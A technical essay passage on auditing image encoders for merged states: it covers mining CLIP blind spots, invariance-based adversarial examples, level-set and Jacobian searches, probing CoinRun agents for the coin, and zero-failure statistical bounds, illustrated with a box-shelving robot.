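| Photographs | Average CLIP similarity | Pairs correct, CLIP | Pairs correct, LLaVA-1.5 |
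|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right, first set | 0.995 | 1.9% | 98.1% |
| On or under, first set | 0.971 | 23.3% | 60.2% |
| Left or right, second set | 0.955 | 10.8% | 100% |
| In front or behind, second set | 0.902 | 7.8% | 97.1% |

LLaVA-1.5 answered almost perfectly on the most similar pairs and did worst on a set of less similar pairs, so similarity didn't predict which pairs would be hard. Li, Koh and Du also fine-tuned CLIP on LLaVA-1.5's training data with the image encoder frozen, added captions with "left" and "right" swapped, and substituted a stronger text encoder. CLIP still answered correctly on fewer than 3% of the left-right pairs in the first set. They conclude that the limitation is probably CLIP's use of the cosine of two vectors to compare a picture with a caption.

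However, CLIP's score, like the similarities in the table, uses one summary vector per picture, while LLaVA-1.5 uses a separate vector for each patch. LLaVA-1.5's success shows that the encoder recorded the positions somewhere, but a planner that received only the summary vector might not be able to recover them.

Another test by Li, Koh and Du concerns CLIP's summary vector itself. On MMVP, LLaVA-1.5 answered 61.7% of single questions but only 25.3% of pairs correctly, which implies that it gave the same answer for both pictures in about 73% of pairs. They therefore tried a more lenient measure, which a model passes if it favours the first picture's caption more strongly for the first picture than for the second, even if it would choose the same caption for both. LLaVA-1.5 passed on 73.3% of pairs and CLIP on 64.0%. Guessing on 150 pairs would usually give between 42% and 58%, so CLIP's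 summary vector retained some of the differences, even though the pairs were selected because CLIP represents their two pictures almost identically.

More training can also help a reader use such traces. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) separates the charts that a CLIP encoder matched to the right caption from those it got wrong. As training continued, LLaVA's accuracy rose steadily even on the charts that CLIP got wrong.

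*Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) argues that two pictures with opposite labels may share enough other content to be justifiably similar. An open and a sealed version of the same box share almost everything, so their representations can have a similarity of 0.99 even if the lid's state can be read from them perfectly. The paper also finds that the distribution of cosine similarities is not a reliable sign of a flawed image representation.

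Li, Koh and Du propose defining an encoder's information loss relative to the model that uses its output. For the box robot, a mined pair of frames is therefore only a candidate merged state until a probe or a retrained reward model also fails to separate them. However, if the planner scores plans by latent distance, the closeness of the two latents is already a defect, even if a better model could tell the frames apart.

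### Changing a picture without changing its latent state

Mining can only find merges among situations that someone has recorded. The second search creates new ones. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define its target, which they call an invariance-based adversarial example. Let G be the part of the network under study and o an oracle, such as a person, that gives the correct label. For a picture x, the search looks for another picture x\* with

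G(x\*) = G(x) and o(x\*) ≠ o(x)

In an audit, G is the encoder and o is the intended reward. The better-known kind of adversarial example does the reverse, changing the network's output but not the correct label.

Such pairs are hard to compute for most networks because the networks discard information layer by layer. Jacobsen and colleagues avoided this by building a fully invertible image classifier. Its output has as many numbers as the picture, and the picture can be recovered exactly from them. The first 1,000 numbers are scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the classifier doesn't use the rest. Its error rate was 29.5%, similar to ordinary networks of the time.

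With this network, no optimisation is necessary. The researchers combined the class scores from one picture with the unused numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture has exactly the first picture's class scores but looks like the second. They call it a metamer, a term from colour science for two lights that look the same despite having different spectra. Almost any content could accompany any set of scores. The method doesn't guarantee natural pictures, because the scores and the unused numbers may not be independent in real data, but the ImageNet results looked close to natural.

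Ordinary encoders require the gradient version, which starts from one picture and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to reduce the squared difference between its class scores and those of another picture. Jacobsen and colleagues applied this method to ResNet152, a standard image classifier, and found the same failure. For the box robot, the auditor would start from a picture of a sealed box and adjust it until its latent state matched that of an open box.

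The standard classification loss permits these merges because it measures only how well the class scores predict the label. If several features identify a class, the scores can rely on a few of them and ignore the others. Jacobsen and colleagues add a second network that predicts the label from the unused numbers, and they train the main network to increase the second network's error. This pushes information about the label into the class scores. The method wouldn't have helped the box robot, since no label in its training data depended on the lid.

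A pair found by adjusting pixels can also arise because the encoder reacts too strongly to noise, even if it records the distinction in ordinary photographs. Suppose photographs of an open box and the same box sealed are 1.2 apart in the latent space, but adding a faint noise pattern to the sealed picture moves its latent state onto the open one's. The optimiser then returns a picture that looks sealed but has the latent state of an open box. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that when the size of the change is unlimited, the same picture can count as an adversarial example of either oversensitivity or a discarded distinction, depending on which original it is compared with.

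The auditor can separate the two cases by checking how far apart the latent states of the unaltered photographs were. Adjusting a simulator's variables instead of the pixels is better still, because every candidate then shows a possible scene.

### Robustness training can create merges

Designers often train networks to give nearly constant outputs when an input changes by less than a set amount. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) argue that this can force a network to ignore changes that matter, because the size of a pixel change is a poor measure of how much it alters an image's meaning. In one of their examples, replacing a tennis ball with a strawberry changes a photograph less, in Euclidean distance between pixels, than an imperceptible alteration does.

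If the box robot's flap covers 48 pixels and opening it changes each by 0.5, the Euclidean size of the change is 0.5 × √48, or about 3.5. Changing all 16,384 pixels by 0.03 gives a size of 3.8. An encoder trained to keep its latent state constant under every change of size 3.8 or less must therefore merge the open and sealed boxes, even though the designers only wanted it to tolerate slight camera noise.

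Jacobsen and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. For each digit, their algorithm looked for a similar training picture of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then edited the original towards that picture, either by changing a few pixels or by changing every pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forty people labelled the results. Their most common label differed from the original digit for 55% of the few-pixel edits and 21% of the every-pixel edits.

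The evidence that robustness training made networks worse is mixed. On the successful few-pixel edits, an ordinary network agreed with the people 54% of the time. Five networks designed to be robust agreed between 27% and 58% of the time, and two of them did slightly better than the ordinary one. The network designed to withstand few-pixel changes agreed only 38% of the time, which fits the argument, but there were just 55 or so such pictures. On the other edits, the ordinary network was wrong every time, so the robust ones could not do worse.

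### Following a level set

A level set is the set of all inputs that give a network the same output. Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, search along one for pictures of other classes. Their algorithm, level set traversal, starts from one picture and moves towards a chosen target. If Δ is the difference between the target and the current picture, and g is the gradient of the model's confidence in the original class, each step follows

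v = Δ − (g·Δ / ‖g‖²) g

The search removes the part of each movement that would change the classifier's confidence and keeps the rest. For common image classifiers, the paths led to pictures that people would place in entirely different classes. Confidence in the original class also stayed high along the straight line between the starting picture and the final one.

An encoder has many outputs, so the auditor has to remove the gradient direction for each latent coordinate. With 32 coordinates and 49,152 pixel values, at least 49,120 independent directions remain. The auditor also has to correct the picture after each step, because straight steps gradually drift off a curved surface.

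If the target is a stored photograph and the path reaches it exactly, the auditor could have learned as much by comparing the two latent states directly. The traversal reveals more than that comparison when it ends at a picture that only resembles the target and still has the original latent state. That picture is artificial, so the auditor again has to check whether faint noise is keeping the latent state unchanged.

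### Directions that the encoder ignores

The local version of this search uses the encoder's Jacobian J, the matrix of rates at which each latent coordinate changes with each input. A small input change δ changes the latent state by approximately Jδ, so when Jδ = 0, the latent state stays the same to a first approximation. Singular value decomposition ranks input directions by how much J stretches them, and the auditor inspects those with stretch factors near zero. Jacobsen and colleagues note that in a linear classifier, the smallest factor governs excessive invariance, while the largest governs sensitivity to small perturbations. Testing for one therefore gives little information about the other.

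In pixel space, the search returns at least 49,120 ignored directions for any encoder with 32 outputs, and most of them look like noise. In a simulator, the auditor can instead differentiate with respect to a few physical variables, such as the flap's angle and the box's height. If the simulator doesn't supply derivatives, the auditor can estimate them by changing each variable slightly and encoding the new picture. The auditor should first scale the variables to comparable ranges, because a factor measured per degree can't be compared with one measured per metre.

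This search can find merges that tests of single features miss. Suppose one unit of flap opening changes two latent coordinates by (0.10, 0.20), and one unit of height changes them by (0.05, 0.10), with no effect on the other coordinates. Opening the flap moves the latent state by about 0.22, so a matched pair may pass the distance test. But opening the flap by one unit while lowering the box by two changes nothing:

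(0.10, 0.20) − 2 × (0.05, 0.10) = (0, 0)

The encoder has therefore merged an open box with a sealed box in a higher position.

A Jacobian describes only how the latent state responds to small changes in one picture. The latent state may not change during the first few degrees of a flap's movement and then change sharply, so the auditor should follow a direction that seems to have no effect far enough to open the flap properly. A local search can also miss states that have been merged. If an encoder records only the squared difference between the flap's angle and 45 degrees, its output is the same at 0 and 90 degrees, even though small movements change it at both positions.

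### Judging the pairs

None of these searches shows whether the intended reward differs between the two states. A simulator can show this only if it computes the intended reward as well as the training reward.

People can judge the pairs instead, as long as they don't know which pictures the search produced. In the digit experiment, Jacobsen and colleagues mixed edited pictures with unaltered ones, and people labelled the unaltered ones almost perfectly. Judged by the most common label, 55 of the 100 few-pixel edits changed the digit, but only 48 did if at least 70% of the judges had to agree on the new label. An auditor should therefore choose the agreement rule before seeing the answers. For the box robot, judges could look at one picture at a time and say what reward the robot should receive for shelving that box.

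Some differences require specialist knowledge. For the radiology benchmark, GPT-4 wrote questions from the images' captions, and a radiologist scored each from 1 to 10 for correctness, relevance and language. Sepehri and colleagues kept a pair only if both of its questions scored at least 5, which left 352 questions.

Human inspection can also replace the reference encoder. *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (2024) describes a benchmark for which researchers took pairs with a CLIP similarity between 0.96 and 0.99 and looked for obvious differences. The 0.99 limit makes the differences easier to spot, but it removes the pairs that CLIP separates least. It would have excluded a typical left-right pair from the first What'sUp set, where the average similarity was 0.995.

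Once the judges agree that a pair matters, the auditor should stage both states with real boxes and encode the photographs. If the latent states are still too close, the merge doesn't depend on an artefact of the search. The auditor should then vary the boxes, lighting and positions to find out how large a class of situations the encoder merges.

### False alarms and missed merges

Unrealistic pictures are the main source of false alarms in searches by optimisation. Jacobsen and colleagues used an image generator to estimate how plausible each edited digit was and choose among the candidates. For the box robot, a generator trained only on sealed boxes might rate every open box as implausible, which would filter out the pictures the auditor needs.

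Mining can produce false alarms when a reference model makes errors. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), which selects examples by comparing models' similarity judgements, reports that a few of its examples seem to result from mistakes in those judgements. A person can easily remove such pairs by looking at them.

Blind spots that both encoders share are harder to deal with, because the search never returns pairs of states that neither encoder can tell apart. For example, if both encoders learned to treat recoloured copies of a picture as equivalent, neither may register the colour of a hazard sticker. Self-supervised encoders can also have gaps. *Fovea-JEPA* (2026) trains a predictor to mark the parts of a video where V-JEPA, a self-supervised encoder, needs extra geometric information to recognise camera motion. References of different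 kinds, such as an image encoder and a depth sensor, are less likely to share a blind spot.

A fixed threshold can miss a merge even when the reference model is good. An open and a sealed version of the same box look so alike that their DINOv2 similarity could easily be above 0.6, and the rule used for MMVP would then discard the pair. Ranking pairs by the ratio of reference distance to audited distance avoids this problem, but the list will then include more pairs that differ only in nuisance features.

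Optimisation can stop at a picture whose latent state is close to the target but not close enough, even when a better picture exists. The result also depends on where the search starts. Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, but made it ignore ten of the coordinates. Changing only those ten could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without affecting the classifier's decision, yet a search that started on the outer sphere found no such failure. The auditor should therefore start from both open and sealed boxes, with many different pictures of each.

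The auditor can test the whole procedure by planting a merge, pasting a closed lid over every open one just before the pictures enter the encoder and then running the search on the original pictures. If the search misses this complete merge of open and closed lids, finding nothing in the unmodified encoder means very little. Even a search that finds the planted merge may miss one confined to flat flaps or torn cardboard, so finding nothing is weak evidence that no merges exist unless it comes with a bound on how much the search could have missed.

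One confirmed pair of states is enough to prove a merge. If their latent states are close but not identical, the proof applies only to downstream models that can't amplify the remaining difference.

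## Whether CoinRun agents represent the coin

The CoinRun agent that runs past a moved coin is a natural case for an audit. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied whether such an agent could avoid its mistake by asking for help in unfamiliar situations. Based on its results, the paper suggests that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, retraining only the output layer could not make the agent seek the coin. However, the paper infers this from when a second network asked for help, which is much less direct evidence than a probe would provide.

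### The help-seeking experiment

Trinh and colleagues trained two agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The weak agent trained on ordinary levels, with the coin at the far right. The expert, which stood in for a human supervisor, trained on levels with the coin in random places. The test levels also had randomly placed coins. At each time step, the weak agent either chose an action itself or asked the expert to choose one. Each experiment used 1,000 levels.

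Five methods triggered requests for help when the weak agent's choice of action was uncertain, for example when its most likely action had a low probability. All five collected more coins than the weak agent did alone. But most of the requests came after the agent reached the right-hand wall, and few came when it encountered the coin in the middle of a level.

The researchers then tried Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map observations from the training levels into the smallest possible sphere, so that a new observation landing far from the centre counts as unusual. One version took the raw picture as input, and the other took the weak agent's latent state from the layer just before the outputs. The latent version performed better than the raw one, but only about as well as asking for help at random times, and its requests for help did not correlate with the coin appearing in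 the middle of the level.

This failure is little evidence that the latent state lacks the coin, because the detector also did poorly on the raw images, which show the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin covers too few pixels to stand out. The detector could miss a small trace of the coin in the latent state for a similar reason, just as a latent distance can miss a feature that a probe can easily decode.

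To find out how well help-seeking could work in principle, they trained two helper policies on the test levels. At each step, each policy chose between the weak agent's action and the expert's. Both policies did far better than all the earlier methods, but asked for help in different situations.

| Input to the helper policy | Help rate, coin present | Help rate, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw picture | 11.4% | 0% |
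| Weak agent's latent state | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy that received the raw image consistently asked for help when the coin appeared mid-level. The policy that received the latent state tended to ask near ledges, regardless of where the coin was. Many coins in its training data lay on ledges, so the expert's help there often led the agent to a coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest the policy learned this strategy because the latent state contained no information about the coin.

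### What the help rates leave open

The helper policy was a poor substitute for a probe because its reward depended on reaching coins, not detecting them. Asking for help near ledges already earned a high reward, so training put little pressure on the policy to learn a harder pattern that revealed the coin. The weak agent had ignored the coin for much the same reason. The paper's appendices cover the anomaly detector, related work and future work, but report no probe trained to detect the coin.

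The scenes with and without a coin also differ in other ways, so the help rates could differ even if the latent state contained no trace of the coin. Suppose the helper policy asked for help at 20% of the steps near ledges and never elsewhere. If 30.5% of the steps with a coin and 67% of those without one were near ledges, the help rates would be 6.1% and 13.4%. In matched pairs of scenes that differed only in the coin, a policy whose latent state was the same with and without the coin would ask for help equally often in both scenes.

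The difference therefore doesn't show that the latent state records the coin, but the ledge explanation doesn't predict it either. If many coins lie on ledges, a policy that asks near ledges should probably ask more often when a coin is present, yet this one asked less than half as often. Perhaps the scenes without a coin had even more ledges, or perhaps the policy did detect some trace of the coin.

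The weak agent's uncertainty at the right-hand wall is another reason for doubt. One interpretation Trinh and colleagues offer is that the agent has recognised that the coin is missing. The network computes its action probabilities from the latent state, so this would require the latent state to differ between a wall with a coin beside it and a wall without one. A simpler explanation is that the unfamiliar position alone could have made the agent uncertain. Touching the coin ended the level in training, so the agent may rarely have stood right against the wall. Testing the agent on pictures taken at the same distance from the wall, with and without the coin, would separate these explanations.

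Even if the penultimate layer has discarded information about the coin, earlier layers may still contain it. In that case, designers could keep the early layers and retrain the later ones.

### Attribution studies

Attribution measures how much each part of a network contributes to one of its outputs. One method starts with a hidden layer's activations at zero and gradually raises them to their actual values. Each activation's contribution is its actual value multiplied by the output's average rate of change with respect to that activation during this process. The contributions add up to the total change in the output.

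*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) recounts how earlier researchers applied attribution to an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels and found that it seemed to assign value to the coin. They identified a feature that responded strongly to coins and raised the value estimate, the network's prediction of future reward. The feature was in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in a picture. In one episode, a yellow-brown background shape next to a wall briefly raised the estimated chance of success from 95% to 98%. The researchers concluded that the network had mistaken the shape for a coin.

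jbkjr and Langosco ran the same published network on levels with moved coins, and it ignored them just as their own agent did. A network can therefore have a feature that responds to coins in training and still run past them later. Whether that feature still responds when the coin moves is less clear. In the new levels, the coin generally received no positive attribution. When jbkjr and Langosco extracted features from these levels, coins appeared in several of them, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and no feature seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. They call these results "somewhat inconclusive".

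Jacob Hilton, who had worked on the original attribution study, pointed out several problems in a comment on the post. The network had trained on the original version of CoinRun, which shows the agent's velocity as grey squares in the top left corner. The moved-coin levels came from the later version in Procgen, a collection of games, and lacked those squares, so the network also faced a change unrelated to the coin. jbkjr and Langosco had also used the new levels both to choose the most important features and to measure their attribution. This selection might have missed a coin feature with a weak but real contribution.

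Hilton's most important point for an audit is that a drop in attribution has two possible causes. Suppose the coin feature has an activation of 5 in training and the value estimate changes by 0.02 per unit of activation, so the contribution is 0.10. After the coin moves, the contribution is 0.01. The activation may have fallen to 0.5, which means the earlier layers detect the coin less well. Or the activation may have stayed at 5 while the rate fell to 0.002, which means the later layers make less use of it. Hilton thought a mixture was likely and suggested measuring the two parts separately.

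Langosco and colleagues later tested their own agent's value estimate more systematically. Using 950 pictures from different stages of levels, they compared the average estimate with and without a visible coin and found no significant effect of the coin at any stage. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level. But the averages could miss an effect if the coin raised the estimate in some pictures and lowered it in others. In their attribution maps, the end wall also had a large weight and the coin occasionally had some, and they acknowledge that the coin might still affect the estimate somewhat.

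More importantly, the value estimate is only one output computed from the latent state. In this agent, a policy network and a value network both receive the output of a shared convolutional network, and they learned different proxies. The value estimate was highest just before the end wall, but the policy kept moving right in the permeable-wall test. Since the two networks can respond so differently to the same features, the coin's lack of effect on one of them doesn't show that the features omit it. There is also weak behavioural evidence that the coin had some influence, including the earlier comparison with a policy that couldn't see the coin. The standard agent in *CoinRun* also collected slightly more coins than a baseline agent, which got 55.50%.

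| Study | Version of the game | Part of the network | Finding about the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attribution study | Original | Third of five convolutional layers | One feature responds strongly to coins |
| jbkjr and Langosco | Trained on original, tested on Procgen | Hidden features | Coins appear in several features, but mostly without positive attribution |
| Langosco and colleagues | Procgen | Value estimate | No significant effect on the average |
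| Trinh and colleagues | Procgen | Penultimate layer | Requests for help don't seem to follow the coin |

These findings come from different networks, so although they are consistent with a single network that detects the coin in its middle layers and discards it before the output, they can't establish that one does. The original attribution study trained its agent for about 2 billion time steps, ten times as many as Langosco and colleagues used. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that even agents which differ only in their random seed can behave differently outside the training distribution.

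### Evidence from a maze

No study published by October 2026 appears to have trained a probe to detect moved coins inside a misgeneralising CoinRun agent. The closest evidence comes from one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese. A study listed by MATS, a research training programme, describes eleven channels (feature maps produced by a convolutional layer) in the agent's network that track the goal's location. Changing these channels partly controlled where the agent went, so the network had kept information about the goal and used it to some extent.

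The blog post *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* describes how one channel in the last convolutional layer behaved when the cheese moved. In training, the cheese was always in the top right 5 by 5 squares. The post looks for channels whose activity changed between two mazes that differed by one wall, which determined whether the path to the cheese led up or right. Channel 121 was highly active when the path led up.

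The author then selected mazes in which this channel was highly active and the agent stood where the paths to the cheese and to the top right corner diverged. With the cheese in its usual region, the path to it led up in 99.5% of these mazes. With the cheese elsewhere, the path led up in only 39%, but the agent still went up in 95%. In most of the remaining mazes, the channel indicated the way to the corner. In mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, the agent found it 40% of the time, and setting the channel to zero raised this to 52%.

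A probe fitted only to the usual mazes could therefore have used this channel to predict the direction of the cheese almost perfectly, and failed once the cheese moved. The coin feature in CoinRun may have the same weakness, because during training the coin always appeared near the end of the level.

### Why reward cannot settle the question

Allchin (2026, *When Does Reward Teach State?*) built a set of tasks to distinguish an agent that hasn't encoded its task's state from one that has but still acts badly. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a small number of states according to the symbols it receives. The agent sees every symbol but not the state. At each step, the agent chooses the next symbol with probability one half, and otherwise the environment draws one at random. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

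Because the rules are known, Allchin can compute the best achievable success rate. Let V(q, r) be that rate from state q with r steps left, p the probability that the agent controls a step, and δ(q, a) the state that follows q after symbol a. Then

V(q, r) = p · maxₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − p) · meanₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

with V(q, 0) equal to 1 for accepting states and 0 for the others. In the parity task, the machine accepts if the number of 1s is even. An agent that has kept count always wins if it controls the last symbol, and wins half the time if it doesn't, so its success rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Random play wins half the time, or 0.67 of the optimum.

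Allchin divided each agent's success rate by the optimum and trained a linear probe to predict the true state from the agent's features. The probe gap is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. The table shows two tasks in which the agent did badly.

| Task | Share of optimal reward | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|
| End the sequence with 1000 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Produce a valid barcode checksum | 0.18 | 0.03 |

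On the checksum task, a network of the same type learned to predict the state perfectly when Allchin trained it on the correct answers, so the failure wasn't due to the network's size or design. Among the nine tasks on which agents fell at least 0.25 short of the optimum, probe gaps ranged from 0.03 to 0.65, so nobody could have told from the rewards which agents had encoded the state.

An agent that acts badly may still use a state that a probe can read from its features. On a task that required the sequence to end with 101, Allchin edited the agent's features to represent a different state and checked whether the action changed as it should. Across five training runs, the action changed correctly in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size. The edits did better than random ones in three runs but not in the other two. A probe and a poor score would not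 have distinguished these two groups of runs.

Agents in Allchin's random tasks rarely earned high reward without representing the state. Of the 106 automata on which the probe did poorly, only two had agents that reached 85% of the optimum. This is weak evidence that CoinRun agents represent the coin, because the random tasks had no proxy designed to coincide perfectly with the goal.

### An experiment that would settle it

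An experiment on CoinRun should start with several agents trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, each from a different random seed. It also needs agents trained with randomly placed coins, to check that the methods can detect a representation of the coin when the network uses one. All the agents should have the same architecture and play the same version of the game.

The researchers would then build matched pairs of scenes with and without a coin, placing the coins independently of ledges and walls. The study *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* used similar matched episodes, in which an agent that collects keys and gems followed the same path towards different objects. One channel's activity varied with the object. The CoinRun scenes should not come only from the weak agent's own play, which may cover too few kinds of situation. When Allchin probed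 features from random play, the number of automata with poor probe results rose from 106 to 112.

Next, researchers would train probes on every layer, from the first convolutional layer to the penultimate one, to predict whether a coin is present and where it is relative to the player. They could follow the design of *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trained separate linear probes for each of three layers of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Some probes read the activations at a single square, and others read a 3 by 3 patch. The CoinRun experiment also needs nonlinear probes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a nonlinear probe identified the contents of an 11 by 11 grid with 75.7% accuracy, compared with 39.1% for a linear one.

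If the agent has a memory, a probe's accuracy can also depend on when in the episode it is applied. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes a probe that predicts which corridor an agent's partner is heading for. Its score was no better than chance at the start of an episode but reached 0.903 out of 1 by the fifth step.

If the probes detect moved coins in an agent's third layer but not in its penultimate one, and detect them in both layers of the agents trained with random coins, the later layers probably discard the information. If the probes also detect moved coins in the first agent's penultimate layer, the suggestion by Trinh and colleagues is wrong for that agent, and the remaining question is whether its policy uses the information.

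An intervention can test this. Let z be a layer's activations for a scene without a coin, z_c the activations for the same scene with one, and w the linear probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The researchers would replace z with

z + [w · (z_c − z)] w

This edit adds the probe's coin signal to the agent's representation of the scene and leaves the other directions unchanged. Researchers would then check whether the agent becomes more likely to move towards where the coin would be, for example by jumping when that spot is overhead. Random edits of the same length provide a baseline, and the agents trained with randomly placed coins show whether the edit can work at all.

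The network may not use the direction the probe finds, even if it uses information about the coin. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) removed individual features from language models and compared the effects with predictions. Predictions based on linear probes got the sign of the effect right in only 17% to 35% of cases, while those based on the model's own gradients got it right in 91% to 97%. The CoinRun researchers should therefore also test the gradient direction before concluding that the policy ignores the coin.

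Finally, they would freeze the network up to the penultimate layer and retrain the output layer on levels with moved coins. The retrained agent might collect more coins just by learning to visit ledges, as the helper policy does. To measure this, they would retrain a second output layer on the same levels with the coins invisible but worth the same reward. If the first agent collects clearly more coins than the second in new levels, its latent state contains information about the coin that a policy can learn to use.

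## Combining the results into a verdict and judging its strength

Nobody appears to have published a full audit of a CoinRun agent, so this worked example is an invented audit of the box robot. The designers have already retrained the robot's reward model on open boxes, so it can respond to a lid wherever the latent state encodes one. They have also capped the model's Lipschitz constant at 4, so it can give a sealed box a reward of 1 and an open box a reward of 0 only if their latent states are at least 0.25 apart. The auditor therefore counts any closer pair as merged.

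### An audit with conflicting results

The auditor trained a probe with the reward model's architecture on recordings from the warehouse. On 1,000 held-out frames, half of them showing open boxes, the probe's predictions of the intended reward had a mean squared error of 0.025. Always predicting 0.5 gives an error of 0.25, so R² is 0.9.

Staff then staged 300 matched pairs on a bench, each with a different box, and the encoder merged none of them. Finally, the auditor searched a simulator by varying the flap's angle and the box's rotation. The search found an open box facing away from the camera, with only a strip of the raised flap visible above the rim. Staff photographed a real box in this position, first open and then sealed. The two latent states were 0.01 apart, although people who saw only the photographs could tell the open box from the sealed one.

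The probe's average error of 0.025 shows that the encoder has kept most of the information about the lid. If the encoder had merged every open box with a sealed one, the unavoidable error on these frames would be 0.25. Sampling error is at most about 0.01 with 1,000 independent frames, which is too small to explain the difference. However, the auditor would also get an average of 0.025 if the encoder merged the boxes completely in one frame in ten and the probe was perfect on the rest, since 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025.

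Splitting the error by camera view shows where it is concentrated. The box has its back to the camera in 40 of the frames, half of them with open lids. The error on those 40 is 0.25, no better than guessing, and on the other 960 it is about 0.016. The auditor should also split the error by whether the lid is open, because the test set has a much larger share of open boxes than the warehouse will. If all the error came from open boxes, the overall error would be 0.005 in deployment, where 10% of boxes are open. If it all came from sealed boxes, it would be 0.045, half the error of always predicting 0.9.

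The 300 pairs are good evidence about the views they cover, but the bench camera never photographed a box from behind. For that view, the confirmed merge overrides the reassuring results from the pairs and the probe. The latent states of the two photographs are so close that the reward model must be wrong by at least 0.48 on one of them. The probe's overall score comes mostly from other views, and a thousand more front-view pairs would add no evidence about the rear view.

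The merge doesn't show that the encoder misses every open lid from behind. The search was designed to find failures, not to sample at random, so its result can't be used to estimate how often the encoder misses one. The probe's error on the 40 frames is consistent with the encoder missing every such lid, but the probe may have had too few of these frames to learn from. Until staff have staged more of these pairs, it is safest to assume that the encoder misses every open lid from behind.

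### The bound from zero failures

A clean result on matched pairs does give a rate, or at least an upper limit on one. Suppose the encoder merges a share p of open boxes with their sealed partners. The chance that n independent pairs include no merge is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

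p ≈ 3/n

For 300 pairs, the limit is 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the same rule to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, provided n is above 30. With 10 pairs, the rule gives a limit of 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%. For 99% confidence, the 3 in 3/n is replaced by 4.6.

A robot that handles 2,000 boxes a day, 10% of them open, handles 200 open boxes a day. A clean result on 300 pairs is therefore compatible with the robot missing two of them a day, or about 730 a year.

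Even this limit holds only if the pairs are independent and sampled the way boxes will arrive in deployment. If staff had photographed 30 boxes ten times each, and merging depended mostly on the box, the effective number of pairs would be closer to 30 and the limit closer to 10%. The bench pairs avoid this problem because each shows a different box. But they include none of the 4% of warehouse boxes that have their backs to the camera, which would happen in only about one in 200,000 random samples of 300. The limit therefore applies only to the other 96% of boxes.

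The rule also works for subgroups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, mentions using it for patients of a particular age or sex. Each subgroup needs its own count, and the count of bench pairs seen from behind is zero.

| View | Open boxes a day | Evidence | Missed open boxes a day, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front or side | 192 | No merges in 300 pairs | 1.9 |
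| Behind | 8 | One confirmed merge, probe no better than guessing | 8 |

The total is about ten a day, five times the figure from the bench pairs alone.

An upper limit is the wrong number for some later decisions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using a cautiously high estimate in a later calculation can backfire. Suppose an older encoder merged 15 of 3,000 pairs, a rate of 0.5%, and a new one merged none of 300. Comparing 0.5% with the new encoder's upper limit of 1% favours the old encoder. But if every merge rate was equally likely before the test, the new encoder's expected rate is 1/302, or 0.33%, which favours the new one.

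The expected rate depends on that starting assumption. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives more weight to very low and very high rates and halves the figure to 0.17%. Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on real information, such as the merge rates of earlier checkpoints. The auditor can report the upper limit as a statement about risk and use an expected rate, stated with its assumptions, to choose between encoders.

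### Retrain, bypass or restrict

The designers still have to address boxes seen from behind. One option is to retrain the encoder with an extra objective that makes it record the lid, as the auxiliary target did for the red ball in the two-ball study. This requires labelled training pictures of open boxes from behind. The auditor would then have to repeat every test on the new encoder, with 300 pairs from behind if the designers want a 1% limit for that view.

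The test needs to be repeated after a repair because the repair can create merges elsewhere, as robustness training can. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) argues that existing defences can't prevent both oversensitivity to tiny changes and merges of this kind.

Another option is to give the reward model the camera picture as well as the latent state. The reward model would need retraining on open boxes seen from behind, but the encoder could stay as it is. However, a planner also scores situations that haven't happened yet, and there are no pictures of those. The current picture is enough if it already shows the box and nothing will open or close the lid on the way to the shelf, but it doesn't help with a box that comes into view halfway through the plan.

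The quickest option is to restrict deployment so that a person handles the 80 boxes a day that have their backs to the camera. The robot needs a separate detector for box orientation, and if the detector misses 5% of these boxes, about 0.4 open ones a day will still get through.

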